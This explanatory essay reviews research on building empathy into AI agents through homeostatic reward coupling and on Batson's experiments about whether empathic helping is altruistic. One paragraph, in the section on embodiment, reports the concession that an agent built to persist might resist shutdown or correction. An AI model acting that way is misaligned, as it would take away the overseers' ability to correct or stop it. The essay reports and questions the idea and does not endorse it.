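In a 2023 *Science Robotics* paper, Man, Damasio and eight co-authors argued that researchers on artificial empathy had concentrated on machines that recognize emotions or display suitable ones, and had overlooked affect, the feeling side of empathy. They thought this approach promotes sociopathic behavior. They wanted machines that are themselves vulnerable and have both affective and cognitive empathy.

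Crable explains the comparison in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for the university. Human sociopaths feel little or no concern for other people's pain. They learn to respond to emotions in a purely intellectual way, but this hardly keeps them from doing harm. Developers give a chatbot the same skill when they teach it to predict what users feel and reply sympathetically. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself."

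His colleague Jonas Kaplan adds that rules can't close the gap, because a model flexible enough to do useful things that nobody anticipated can also do unanticipated harm. Roshni Lulla, Kaplan's doctoral student, finds that a little prompting is enough to make chatbots take on psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic personalities, while strongly prosocial prompts leave them roughly neutral. Her results suggest that prompting is a poor way to instill concern. They don't show that vulnerability would work better, because none of her chatbots had a body or a balance to look after.

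The comparison with sociopaths also has a weak point. Crable notes that sociopaths at least fear consequences for themselves, whereas today's AI has no pain or fear of death to hold it back. But sociopaths also have interests of their own that give them reasons to exploit people. A machine without such interests lacks those reasons, though it might acquire them if it were built to preserve itself. The proposal therefore depends on its second step, making other people's welfare part of what the machine regulates.

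Crable describes one way to build concern out of self-regulation, based on Damasio's work. Programmers would choose some internal variables to represent the machine's "health", and undesirable actions would upset them while good actions steadied them. Damasio has a US patent on his idea. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions are bad, and the machine's discomfort then works like a punishment, so this method is closer to Batson's reward-and-punishment path than to his distress path. The experiments so far have instead let the other person's condition disturb the machine directly, whatever the machine has done.

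### Drive, reward and coupling

The mathematics comes from Keramati and Gutkin's theory of hunger. The drive, D, measures how far an internal variable is from its set point. In two of the three worlds described below, the set point for energy is 0 and the drive is the square of the energy level, so energies of −0.2 and −0.5 give drives of 0.04 and 0.25.

The reward for a single step is

r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

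The reward equals beta times the drop in drive from the present step (t) to the next (t+1). Beta is a positive constant that sets the scale. A rise in drive gives a negative reward.

Suppose β is 100 and a piece of food raises energy by 0.1. An agent that eats when its energy is −0.5 moves to −0.4, so its drive falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and it gets a reward of 9. An agent that eats at −0.2 moves to −0.1 and gets a reward of 3. An agent that eats when already at 0 overshoots and gets a reward of −1.

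The agent learns by trial and error to make the sum of its future rewards as large as possible. Later rewards count for a little less than earlier ones, because each further step multiplies them by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number below 1. With the reward defined as a fall in drive, the sum over all future steps works out as

β[D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)]

D₀ is the drive the agent starts with, which it can't change. It can raise the total only by keeping later drives low. Going hungry on purpose to enjoy a bigger meal doesn't raise the total, because the bigger reward never makes up for the earlier rise in drive.

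Coupling changes what the drive includes:

D = D_self + w·D_partner

In words, the agent's drive equals its own drive plus w times its partner's drive. When the weight w is 0, the partner doesn't matter to the agent, and when w is 1, the partner matters as much as the agent itself. Suppose a well-fed agent has an energy of 0, its partner has an energy of −0.6, and w is 0.5. The partner's drive is 0.36, so the agent's drive is half of that, 0.18, which is what it would be if the agent were alone with an energy of about −0.42.

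Combining the two equations gives a reward equal to the agent's own relief plus w times the partner's relief. A programmer could have written the same reward without thinking of empathy, by adding a bonus whenever the partner's drive fell. The equation therefore applies equally well to an agent upset by its partner's hunger and to one that has its partner's welfare as a second goal.

### Sharing food through the mesh

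Frans de Waal reported in 1997 that brown capuchin monkeys sometimes share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, built a simulation modeled on this behavior. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can't act. Each has an energy level that is either High or Low. At every step, a High level turns Low with probability 0.1, and a Low level stays Low until the agent gets food. The Possessor chooses at each step between eating, which makes its own level High, and passing, which makes the Partner's level High. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both.

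In this world, Yoshida and Man set the drive at about 0.05 for High and 3 for Low. The table gives the Possessor's expected reward for one step, calculated from these rules with β at 1 and w at 0.5, the weight they used.

| Possessor / Partner | No coupling: eat | No coupling: pass | Coupling: eat | Coupling: pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / Low | 0 | −0.29 | 0 | +1.18 |
| Low / Low | +2.94 | 0 | +2.94 | +1.47 |
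| High / High | 0 | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.29 |

Without coupling, passing food is never the better choice, because it leaves the Possessor at risk of turning Low. With coupling, a Possessor that has eaten does best to feed a hungry Partner. When both are hungry, it feeds itself first, because its Partner's relief counts only half as much as its own. A rescue robot that gave its patient's relief the same half weight would also help itself first when both were in equal need.

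Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under four conditions, 20 times each.

| Condition | Can the Possessor observe the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's drive count in the Possessor's? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

Only the affective and full agents kept both themselves and their partners alive for long. Agents in the other two conditions rarely passed food, and their runs did not get longer with training. The cognitive agents could see that their partners were starving, but seeing this changed none of the numbers in the uncoupled columns above. Their failure follows almost directly from the reward, and the training confirmed that they did not learn to share for some other reason.

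Uncoupled agents might have found a reason to help, because a partner's collapse ended the run for both. But when a Possessor eats at every step, its drive no longer falls, so it gets no reward for continuing and forfeits none when the run stops. Sanyal, whose much simpler agents also helped only when coupled, removed this complication by letting the helper continue after its partner died.

The two coupled conditions differed in a less predictable way. The affective agents could not observe the Partner's energy, so they passed food very often and kept their partners oversupplied. The full agents passed food more selectively, when the Partner was Low. Coupling gave the agents a reason to help, and observing the Partner's energy let them help when it was useful.

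### Fetching, carrying and rescue

In the second world, the Possessor has to fetch the food from the right end of a row of five positions, while the Partner is stuck at the left end. To help, the Possessor has to pick up the food, carry it past the point where it could have eaten it, and hand it over. Energy is now continuous. It falls by 0.003 at each step, food adds 0.1, and the run ends if either agent's energy leaves the range −1 to 1.

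The third world is an open field in which both agents can move, gather food, eat it and give it away. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can't move, and only its partner can save it. While both agents are mobile, each also has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy straight to −0.7. Energy falls by 0.001 per step here, so a stranded agent has about 300 steps before its energy reaches −1 and the run ends.

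Agents in the none and cognitive conditions did not learn to help in either world, while coupled agents did. In one sequence from the field, a red agent collects a food pellet and comes back to share it with an immobile blue agent, which then starts moving again.

The two agents in the field shared one network and learned from pooled experience, so if one learned to rescue, the other did too. The helpful agents were therefore helping copies of themselves, which is an easier case than a machine helping a human. The partners in the other two worlds were passive. None of these agents dealt with a partner that exaggerated its hunger or took food without giving any back.

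### Working out a partner's hunger from its expression

In the first experiments, the simulation gave the Possessor its partner's exact energy level, which no animal or robot gets. In 2025, Yoshida and Man tried a more realistic version in which each agent shows an outward expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed function computes from its energy level. The function is set at random at the start, but both agents share it, just as animals of one species show hunger or fear in similar ways.

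The Possessor has no access to its partner's energy level, but it can read its own energy and expression. It uses these pairs to train a decoder, a small network that estimates energy from expression, by reducing the squared difference between the estimated and true levels. The Possessor then applies the decoder to its partner's expression to estimate the partner's energy. Similarly, a person who has noticed that her own shoulders drop when she is tired might infer that a friend whose shoulders drop is tired too.

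The estimate replaces the true value in the coupling equation. With it, the affective and full agents again learned to help in both the food-sharing world and the row of five positions, and the cognitive agents again did not. For comparison, Yoshida and Man also ran the row world with untrained decoders. The table shows how many steps both agents survived, averaged over 20 runs, with a 95% confidence interval.

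| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, sees the raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, sees the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, sees the raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, sees the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

With a trained decoder, the coupled pairs lasted between six and eight times as long as the cognitive pairs. A partner that starts at its set point and gets no food would run out of energy after about 333 steps, so the cognitive pairs lasted roughly as long as they would have if the partner had never been fed.

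In the right-hand column, coupled agents relied on an untrained decoder, which turns the partner's expression into a more or less arbitrary number, yet they still kept their partners alive three to five times as long as the cognitive agents did. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and have no firm explanation. They did not see it in the food-sharing world, where energy is either High or Low, and they suggest that it may be related to energy being continuous in the row. Perhaps the arbitrary number still shifts gradually as the partner's energy changes, so that in some runs feeding the partner happens to move the number in the right direction. That would fit the wide intervals, since the effect would vary from one random decoder to the next.

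Training clearly improved survival in the full condition, where the intervals do not overlap. In the affective condition they overlap a good deal, so the benefit of training is less certain there.

An agent with an untrained, arbitrary decoder is steadying a number that does not estimate its partner's hunger, yet in some runs it still feeds the partner. An observer who saw only the feeding could easily take it for concern.

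The decoder works because both agents express hunger in the same way. Learning what its own low battery looks like would teach a robot nothing about human faces unless its designers gave it human expressions or trained it on people. Yoshida and Man explicitly assume "some level of physiological similarity."

### Caring for others in order to last

Yoshida and Man built the partner's state into the agent's drive. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that a machine might come to care about others without this, provided it has a body it can lose. Christov-Moore was also first author of the 2023 article on sociopathic machines, and Damasio co-authored both papers.

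They require two conditions, taken from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The agent must be part of the world it acts on, so that events can damage its sensors, its motors or the program that chooses its actions. It must also be mortal, meaning that it can enter states from which it will never recover. Most simulated agents start again after a failure, but in the physical world undoing a change takes time and energy. Putting the lid back on a glass jar is easy, restoring a smashed jar is far harder, and an agent cannot undo its own death.

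An agent that has to last in such a world benefits from keeping its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure this with empowerment, which is how much influence an agent's actions have over its future states. In the simplest case, where every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent with eight possible outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment. A dead agent has zero, because it can no longer influence its future states.

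Other agents can add to an agent's options or take them away. A robot with a working partner, for example, can lift a beam too heavy to lift alone. So an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to keep its partner able to act, which makes helping what Christov-Moore and colleagues call "instrumentally valuable". This kind of care is egoistic by Batson's definitions. The partner's welfare matters because it serves the agent's survival, and the reason to help would lapse if the partner stopped being useful.

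They also argue that no agent controls even its own body perfectly, so where the self ends depends partly on what the agent can reliably predict and coordinate with. A dependable partner could come to count as part of the self, and looking after the partner would then be a way of looking after oneself. Cialdini and colleagues proposed something similar about people who see part of themselves in those they help.

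The evidence for either argument is thin. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation of an agent and its pet, in which the agent aims for as much variety as possible in its future actions and states. When the programmers made the agent take the pet's states into account, it gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move around more. This behavior depended on including the pet, much as the behavior of Yoshida and Man's agents depended on coupling.

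Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite Yoshida and Man's results, which are hard to reconcile with the claim that self-preservation leads to care. In the open field, each agent would eventually be stranded and need the other's help, yet the uncoupled agents never learned to rescue anybody, probably because they hardly looked ahead. Their discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for less than one ten-thousandth of an immediate one, and each agent had an accident only about once every 2,000 steps. The experiment therefore did not test whether self-preservation leads to care in the long run. Christov-Moore and colleagues leave the question of whether maximizing empowerment leads to care to future work.

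They see a safety benefit in mortality too. An agent that has learned how much can't be undone should be wary of drastic, irreversible acts, the most dangerous kind a powerful system could commit. But it could not undo its own shutdown either, and they admit that an agent built to persist might resist being switched off or corrected. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities. No experiment yet supports either claim.

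### Personal distress, by the designers' own account

Yoshida and Man begin both versions of their work by observing that when people see others suffer, "we often experience personal distress and feel compelled to help." Their agents model that experience. A partner's hunger raises the agent's own drive, and the agent acts to reduce it. Batson classes the motive to relieve one's own distress as egoistic. So if the agents work as their designers describe, they model the motive that Batson's experiments tried to rule out in people who feel empathic concern.

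Elsewhere the two researchers describe the result differently, concluding after the food-sharing experiment that the minimal requirement for helping is "an internalized motivation for the well-being of others." Taken literally, that is close to Batson's definition of altruistic motivation. Both descriptions fit the coupled reward, and both predict that the agent will feed its partner. The experiments could not distinguish between them, because during a run an agent in any of the three worlds could remove its partner's share of the drive only by getting the partner fed.

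## Do people who feel empathy still help when they can walk away?

Unlike Yoshida and Man's agents, people can usually walk away from someone who needs help. If people help only to end their own distress, they should help less when leaving is easy. In 1981 Batson and four colleagues published two experiments that tested this prediction.

### Taking Elaine's place

In the first experiment, 44 women each watched on a monitor as a young woman called Elaine received uncomfortable electric shocks. They did not know that Elaine was fictional. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* (2021) retells the story they heard, in which Elaine turned out to be especially sensitive to the shocks. The experimenter asked each participant to take the shocks in Elaine's place.

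Some participants could leave if they refused to help, while others had to keep watching. Batson's team also told each woman that Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to her own or very different, assuming that people feel more empathy for someone similar. This made four groups of 11.

Aversive-arousal reduction and Batson's hypothesis both predict that women who feel little empathy will help less when they can easily leave. If the same is true of women who feel a lot of empathy, the results should show two main effects, with women helping more when leaving is hard, at both levels of empathy, and more when they feel strong empathy, whether leaving is easy or hard. If Batson is right, helping should be low only among women who feel little empathy and can easily leave, and high in the other three groups.

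The theories therefore make different predictions for only one group, the empathic women who were free to leave. Ten of those 11 women offered to take the shocks. This was the highest rate of any group, according to Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies*.

Similarity produces empathy indirectly, and it may produce other things, such as liking. For the second experiment, Batson's team gave 48 women a placebo that the women believed was a drug called Millentana. The team told half of them to expect warmth and sensitivity as a side effect, and the other half to expect uneasiness. A woman who watches Elaine will probably feel both warmth and uneasiness. If she thinks the pill is causing the uneasiness, she should take the rest of what she feels to be concern for Elaine, and if she thinks it is causing the warmth, she should take the rest to be distress.

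The table gives the number of women in each group who offered to help.

| Group | Leaving was easy | Leaving was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, low empathy (Elaine different) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Experiment 1, high empathy (Elaine similar) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Experiment 2, low empathy (pill "causes" warmth) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Experiment 2, high empathy (pill "causes" uneasiness) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
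| Both experiments, low empathy | 6 of 23 (26%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Both experiments, high empathy | 20 of 23 (87%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

The low-empathy and high-empathy women in the second experiment reported equal uneasiness and differed only in warmth. If people leave because they are uneasy, the two groups should have left about equally often when leaving was easy. But 10 of the 12 high-empathy women helped, compared with 4 of the 12 low-empathy women.

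Neither theory explains why empathic women in the second experiment helped less when leaving was hard, but a gap of three people between groups of 12 often arises by chance. Combining the two experiments makes the estimates a little more precise. An easy exit lowered helping by 44 percentage points among the low-empathy women. Among the high-empathy women, helping was 17 points higher when leaving was easy, with a 95% interval from about 7 points lower to 40 points higher. So an easy exit may still slightly discourage empathic people, but the experiments are evidence against a drop nearly as large as the one in the low-empathy group.

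### Carol and Charlie

Toi and Batson's 1982 experiment used no shocks. Oster (1991) describes the design in detail, because he tried to repeat it, in *The Effects of Personal Norms and Responsibility Denial on Volunteering to Help*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University. Participants heard a recorded interview with Carol, a student in need of help. The experimenters asked half of them to imagine her experience and the other half to attend to the facts. The first group rated themselves higher on adjectives such as "compassionate", and the second on adjectives such as "upset".

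In this experiment, participants for whom escape was easy believed they would never see Carol, while the others believed they would see her every week in their psychology discussion group. As before, helping was low only among people who had attended to the facts and did not expect to see her. Seeing someone every week after refusing to help her brings embarrassment as well as distress, so this experiment tests a somewhat broader selfish motive than the Elaine experiments did.

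In 1983 Batson and his colleagues switched from trying to create empathy to measuring it. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Personal Distress and Empathy as Determinants of Helping* (2016) describes one of these studies, in which women watched Elaine and men watched a man called Charlie. Participants who could leave easily had to watch only the first two of ten shock trials, while the others had to watch all ten. During the second trial the victim began to look uncomfortable and asked for a glass of water. In the pause, participants filled in a questionnaire about their feelings, and the experimenter then asked whether they would change places with the victim.

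When leaving was easy, people who felt mostly empathy took on more shocks than people who felt mostly distress. When leaving was hard, the distressed people took on more, which fits Batson's view of personal distress, since helping was then their only way to end it. But the experimenters didn't assign people to feel empathy or distress. Those who felt compassionate may have been more generous in general, which would explain why they helped when they could have left.

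Oster notes an exception to the pattern: people who felt strong empathy did leave when helping required a large sacrifice, which Batson attributed to self-concern overriding their empathy. His hypothesis allows for this, but that weakens the test, because staying counts as support for altruism, while his side can explain leaving by saying the sacrifice was too great. Evidence against him would have to show empathic people leaving when the sacrifice was one they would readily make if they couldn't leave.

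### Leaving with the memory

Participants with an easy exit could stop watching Elaine, but they may have expected to keep thinking about her. As the arithmetic for the man on the platform showed, a selfish person who would still feel some distress after leaving may walk away when mildly upset and help when very upset. That would produce a low rate of helping in one group and high rates in the other three without any altruism.

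The second Elaine experiment is harder to explain this way, because the high-empathy women were no more uneasy than the others. An egoist would have to add that tender feelings are themselves painful, and that people expect them to last longer than uneasiness. *Premature Release of the Prime*, a chapter in a later book by Batson, mentions research suggesting that leaving gave participants in the early experiments a psychological escape as well as a physical one. It also discusses a direct test of the objection.

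In two experiments, Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009, *Altruism or psychological escape*) varied how much empathy participants felt for a person in need and whether they expected to remember that person afterwards. Someone who expects to forget can refuse to help without fearing painful memories. If empathic people help only to avoid such memories, those who expect to forget should help no more than people who feel little empathy.

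In both experiments, empathic participants still helped more than others when they expected to forget the other person's suffering. Stocks and colleagues concluded that empathy evokes an altruistic motive rather than a wish to reduce one's own arousal. Their first experiment also suggested that the wish to escape from thoughts of another's suffering may be a motive for helping, separate from the one that empathy produces.

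This answers the objection well, though it depends on participants believing that they would forget. People who doubted it would have acted as if they were going to remember, so the experiment would have found no effect of forgetting whatever their motives. The hint of a separate escape motive in the first experiment is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that at least some participants took the prospect of forgetting seriously.

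Forgetting the next day also comes too late to prevent the guilt a person may feel when about to refuse someone they feel sorry for.

### Leaving with a good excuse

Batson's side tested guilt by giving people excuses, which are another kind of exit.

In two studies that Batson and Shaw review, Fultz, Batson and others tested whether people who feel empathy help only to avoid others' disapproval. They gave female students a chance to help a lonely young woman. Some students believed that she and the experimenter would both know if they refused, and others believed that nobody would. Students who felt more empathy were more likely to help even when nobody would know.

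People can feel guilty in private, so three studies published in 1988 gave participants a reason to forgive themselves for not helping. In one, the form for pledging time to help a young woman showed what seven other students had decided. On some forms five of the seven had pledged, and on others only two had. Participants who felt little empathy pledged less often when most of the others had refused, but those who felt a lot of empathy did not.

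Another study offered participants two tasks, one with numbers and one with letters. Each correct answer on one task earned them a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, and each correct answer on the other spared a fellow student one electric shock. Some participants learned that most people preferred the kind of task that earned raffle tickets, so they could choose it and tell themselves that they just liked that kind of task. This excuse didn't change the empathic participants' willingness to help either.

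In the third study, participants could offer to take the remaining shocks for someone who was reacting badly to them, but they first had to pass a qualifying test. The experimenters told some participants that most students pass and others that most fail. Someone who only wants to avoid blame can volunteer for the test they believe is hard, make little effort and fail without feeling guilty. Participants with little empathy did worse when told that most students fail, which suggests that some of them did this. Participants with a lot of empathy did better when told the same thing.

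An egoist can still object that a hard test gives people an excuse for failing, but not for failing on purpose. Someone who would feel guilty about not trying has to try, and has to try harder when the standard is higher. A 1987 study by Cialdini and colleagues also suggests that empathic people care about appearances. Oster reports that in that study, people's tendency to give socially desirable answers was associated with helping only if they were oriented towards empathy with the victim. Oster calls the evidence on this point mixed.

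### How far to trust the pattern

By 1991 Batson and Shaw had counted more than half a dozen experiments that crossed empathy with ease of escape, and they reported that all of them supported the empathy-altruism hypothesis. This consistency is impressive, but most of the experiments came from Batson and his collaborators and used small groups of students and similar stories. The crucial prediction is that an easy exit makes *no* difference to empathic people, and an experiment with groups of 11 or 12 would often miss a moderate difference.

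The experiments also depend on deception. Elaine was fictional, and a participant who guessed this could volunteer for shocks without much fear. Researchers usually asked participants whether they had been suspicious. According to Oster, 11% of participants in Toi and Batson's study were suspicious, compared with 7 or 8% in similar studies by other researchers. In his own study, 7 of the 74 people who returned a follow-up questionnaire were suspicious, and excluding them hardly changed his results. These questions would miss participants who suspected something but didn't say so.

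Another difficulty is that researchers can't produce empathy directly. They use similarity, a placebo or instructions about how to listen, and each of these may change more than the feeling. An instruction to imagine Carol's experience, for instance, also suggests that the experimenter hopes for a kind response. McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, pooled experiments that used such instructions. They found that, compared with no instructions, telling people to stay objective lowered their empathic concern, while telling them to imagine the other's feelings did not significantly raise it. So the experiments may be comparing people who react as they normally would, the "high-empathy" group, with people who hold their sympathy back, the "low-empathy" group. If anything, this makes the results more relevant to everyday life.

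Oster's thesis shows that the procedure could be hard to reproduce in another laboratory. Batson shared his materials, and Oster hired local actors to record new tapes. In Oster's first study, the listening instructions did not produce a significant difference in empathy between the groups. In his second, he dropped the instructions and measured what people felt. Empathy correlated with helping when escape was hard (r = 0.26), but the correlation was smaller and not significant when escape was easy (r = 0.12). Batson's theory predicts that empathy matters most when people can easily leave. With about 50 people in each condition, though, chance could well explain the gap between the two correlations, so this result fails to confirm the theory but is not strong evidence against it.

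Oster did find one low group and three high ones, but he sorted people by how strongly they felt morally obliged to help others.

| Sense of obligation | Leaving was easy | Leaving was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6 of 22 helped (27%) | 13 of 27 helped (48%) |
| Strong | 19 of 25 helped (76%) | 17 of 26 helped (65%) |

People with a strong sense of obligation also felt more empathy, but this did not explain their helping, because the pattern remained when Oster allowed for differences in empathy. This is a problem for anyone who treats the pattern as a distinctive sign of altruism. The pattern shows that leaving doesn't satisfy the helper's motive, which is true of several motives besides concern. Going home doesn't satisfy someone who wants to do her duty, or someone who wants to avoid feeling that she has failed in it.

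Oster's participants got a personal letter from Carol asking for help and another from her professor, whereas in Batson's 1983 studies the experimenter did the asking. This difference may have mattered. Oster thought the letters made it hard for anyone to deny responsibility.

### Concern and distress in other studies

Researchers outside this debate have mostly asked the simpler question of whether concern and distress go with different amounts of helping. The developmental psychologist Nancy Eisenberg and her colleagues studied this in children, using facial expressions and heart rates as well as what the children said, since small children are not good at describing their feelings. *Attachment Insecurity and Altruistic Behavior among Chinese Adolescents* (2022) summarizes the wider research as showing that sympathy tends to go with more helping, while personal distress goes with less helping,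 or makes no difference, when people can get away from the person who upsets them.

Both Batson and the Piliavins would predict that result for distress. The finding on sympathy favors Batson more, but sympathetic people may differ from others in many ways, including the sense of obligation that Oster measured.

Jarrett (2016) describes a field test in which Richard Bethlehem and his colleagues staged a bicycle accident beside a university footpath, with the cyclist on the ground next to his upturned bike. Passers-by who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire were more likely to stop and help. The test answers some of the worries about Batson's setting, because it took place outside the laboratory and people could simply keep walking. However, we can't tell from a general empathy score whether the people who stopped were sorry for the cyclist or couldn't bear to leave him there.

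Empathy doesn't always make people more generous. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (2019) tested this with a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. The dictators did a common perspective-taking exercise meant to increase their empathy for the recipient and so make them give more, but they did not give more. Batson's model requires that people perceive a need, and someone waiting for a share of the money may not seem to be in need. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the exercise reliably produces concern, or that concern reliably produces gifts.

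In *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* (2015), FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues tested how much money people would give up to spare someone else pain. Each participant started with £20 and went through 20 rounds in a brain scanner. In every round they could keep up to £1, but the more they kept, the stronger the electric shock another person received. They then watched a video of that person's reaction and rated their own distress. At the end, a random multiplier could turn what they had kept into as much as £200. The videos were prerecorded, but 17 of the 19 participants seemed to believe the setup was real, and the researchers excluded the other two.

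Participants kept £12.71 on average, and only one chose the no-shock option more than once. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring proneness to empathic concern gave up more money (a correlation of 0.53). Proneness to personal distress was not significantly correlated with giving (0.16). FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that concern, not distress, motivates costly altruism.

Their evidence for the first half of that conclusion is better than for the second. With 17 people, the true correlation for concern could be from about 0.07 to 0.80, and the correlation for distress from about −0.35 to 0.6. These ranges overlap so much that the study can't show that concern matters more. Distress did have an effect from one round to the next. When a video upset participants more, they tended to choose a weaker shock in the following round, whatever their general level of concern.

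Participants in FeldmanHall's task could leave at any point without losing their hourly pay, an option the researchers included because of Batson's argument about escape. But the participants' own choices caused the shocks, so leaving would presumably have ended them. In Batson's experiments, Elaine went on suffering after the participant left, so leaving could satisfy a wish not to see her suffer but not a wish to help her. A participant who quit FeldmanHall's task could have done so for either reason.

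When participants watched the results of their more generous choices, brain scans showed more activity among those prone to concern in several regions that other studies link to reward and attachment, including the ventral tegmental area and the caudate. FeldmanHall and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a caregiving system that moves people to respond to others' distress. A defender of egoism might argue instead that concerned people pay for the pleasure of having been kind.

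## Does comfort from another source replace helping?

The escape experiments could not test Cialdini's theory that empathic people help to cheer themselves up, because leaving does not lift a low mood. To test it, researchers had to offer people another way to feel better, such as money, praise or a cheerful film, and see whether those who felt empathy became less willing to help.

The comfort has to be strong enough for the test to be fair. Suppose the woman's crying has lowered the man's mood by 10 units. Comforting her would restore up to 8 units, but the awkwardness and lost time would lower his mood by 4, so he gains 4 by helping. If he first gets a phone call with a job offer that restores 7 units, comforting her can restore only the remaining 3, which is less than the 4 he would lose, so he doesn't help. If the call brings only a small piece of good news that restores 3 units, comforting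 her can still restore the other 7, so he helps. A purely selfish man may therefore still help after a mild comfort.

### Money, praise and a drug that freezes moods

Cialdini, Schaller and four colleagues published two experiments on this in 1987. In the first, they induced empathy for someone in need. Before asking for help, they gave some participants an unexpected reward of money or praise. Empathic participants who got the reward helped less than those who did not.

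In the second experiment, Cialdini's group gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. Someone who believes this and helps only to feel better should stop helping, while someone who wants the other person to be well should carry on, since the drug does nothing about that person's need. As Cialdini had predicted, empathic participants who thought their mood could not change helped less. Their helping was also more closely related to their reported sadness than to their reported concern.

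Researchers had already used a supposedly mood-fixing drug to study ordinary sadness. They put some people in a sad mood and others in a happy one, then convinced half of each group that the drug had temporarily fixed their mood. The sad people became more helpful only if they thought their mood could change. The happy people became more helpful either way, presumably because they had no bad mood to escape. This is good evidence that sad people sometimes help to cheer themselves up, but it does not show that empathy makes people helpful by making them sad.

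Batson and Shaw object that the procedure in the 1987 experiments may have distracted participants. A phone call with a job offer cheers the man on the platform, but it also takes his mind off the woman. On Batson's account, concern depends on thinking about the other person's situation, so anything that interrupts those thoughts weakens both the concern and the wish to help. Batson and Cialdini would then both expect a surprise payment to reduce helping, though for different reasons. Hearing about a drug that freezes moods could have a similar effect, because it turns people's attention to their own feelings.

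In 1988 Schroeder, Dovidio and three colleagues tried a similar mood-fixing drug and did not find support for Cialdini's theory. The conflict is hard to resolve because each result has another possible explanation. Distraction could have caused the drop in helping that Cialdini saw. Schroeder's participants may have doubted that a pill could freeze their mood, in which case they would have behaved as if helping might still cheer them up, and this could have hidden a drop.

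### Something cheering on the way

Batson and Shaw recommend a different procedure. The experimenter tells participants that something pleasant is coming and that they will get it free whether or not they help. This avoids interrupting their thoughts about the person in need with a gift, and it doesn't require them to believe in a strange drug. If empathic people are seeking a better mood, they should rely on the promised treat and decline to help.

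Schaller and Cialdini ran an experiment of this kind in 1988 and reported support for the mood theory, though they admitted the evidence was weak. The amount of help participants offered fitted the mood theory better than Batson's, but the difference was statistically reliable only when the researchers added the time of semester to the analysis afterwards, without correcting for the extra test. Without such corrections, a researcher who tries five independent analyses on pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 23% chance of at least one. The proportion of participants who helped at all fitted Batson's theory at least as well as the mood theory.

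Batson and six colleagues published two experiments in 1989 with much the same design. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, describes how they convinced participants that a short video would change their mood. They told some participants that the video was of a type that earlier research had shown to "cause strong feelings of happiness and pleasure", and others that it was of a type that causes moderate sadness. Each participant then had to name a film or television show that might belong to the type, and the experimenter assured them that it was a good example. Later checks showed that participants expected the video to affect their mood as described.

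In one experiment, participants could take electric shocks in place of another student of their own sex. In the other, they could give time to help a young woman support her younger brother and sister after their parents had died. Empathic participants still tended to help when they expected the happy video. Batson and Shaw report that the results of both experiments matched the predictions of Batson's theory, not Cialdini's.

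These are better tests than a surprise payment, because Batson's team checked that people expected to feel good and arranged for that feeling to come whether or not they chose to help. But like the escape experiments, they were small, and a small study can easily miss a modest drop in helping. The basic link between empathy and helping is better supported. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed it in 2018 with 680 online participants and a preregistered analysis plan, though their result does not bear on why empathic people help.

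In 1991 Batson and Shaw judged the mood theory "probably wrong" but added that they might be mistaken. Cialdini kept looking for a rival explanation, but by 1997 he and his colleagues were calling Batson's theory "easily the most research productive" of those that relate empathy to the question of selflessness.

### Which problem the helper wants to solve

Cialdini's theory also implies that empathic people should not be particular about which good deed they do. If empathy makes them sad and doing good cheers them up, one good deed should work about as well as another.

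Dovidio, Allen and Schroeder tested this in 1990 with a young woman who had two different problems. Participants heard about one of them. To induce empathy, the experimenters asked some participants to take her perspective, then gave everyone a chance to help her. The empathic participants were more likely to help than the others, but only with the problem that had aroused their empathy. In the platform story, a man who feels for the woman because her father is ill would be more willing than other passengers to help her reach the hospital, but no more willing to help her carry a heavy suitcase.

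This result is difficult for the mood theory, which explains helping by a general wish to feel better, because a sad person could also have felt better by helping her with her other problem. It is less of a problem for the Piliavins' theory that people want to end an upsetting sight. If her father's illness upsets the man, carrying her suitcase does not remove the source of that particular distress.

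A close friend would normally care about all of the woman's troubles, but in Batson's model of altruism, empathic concern produces a wish to have a particular need met. Dovidio's participants seem to have had a wish that narrow.

### Wanting to be the one who helps

If empathic people help for the extra praise or pride it earns them, they should be disappointed to learn that the problem has ended without their help.

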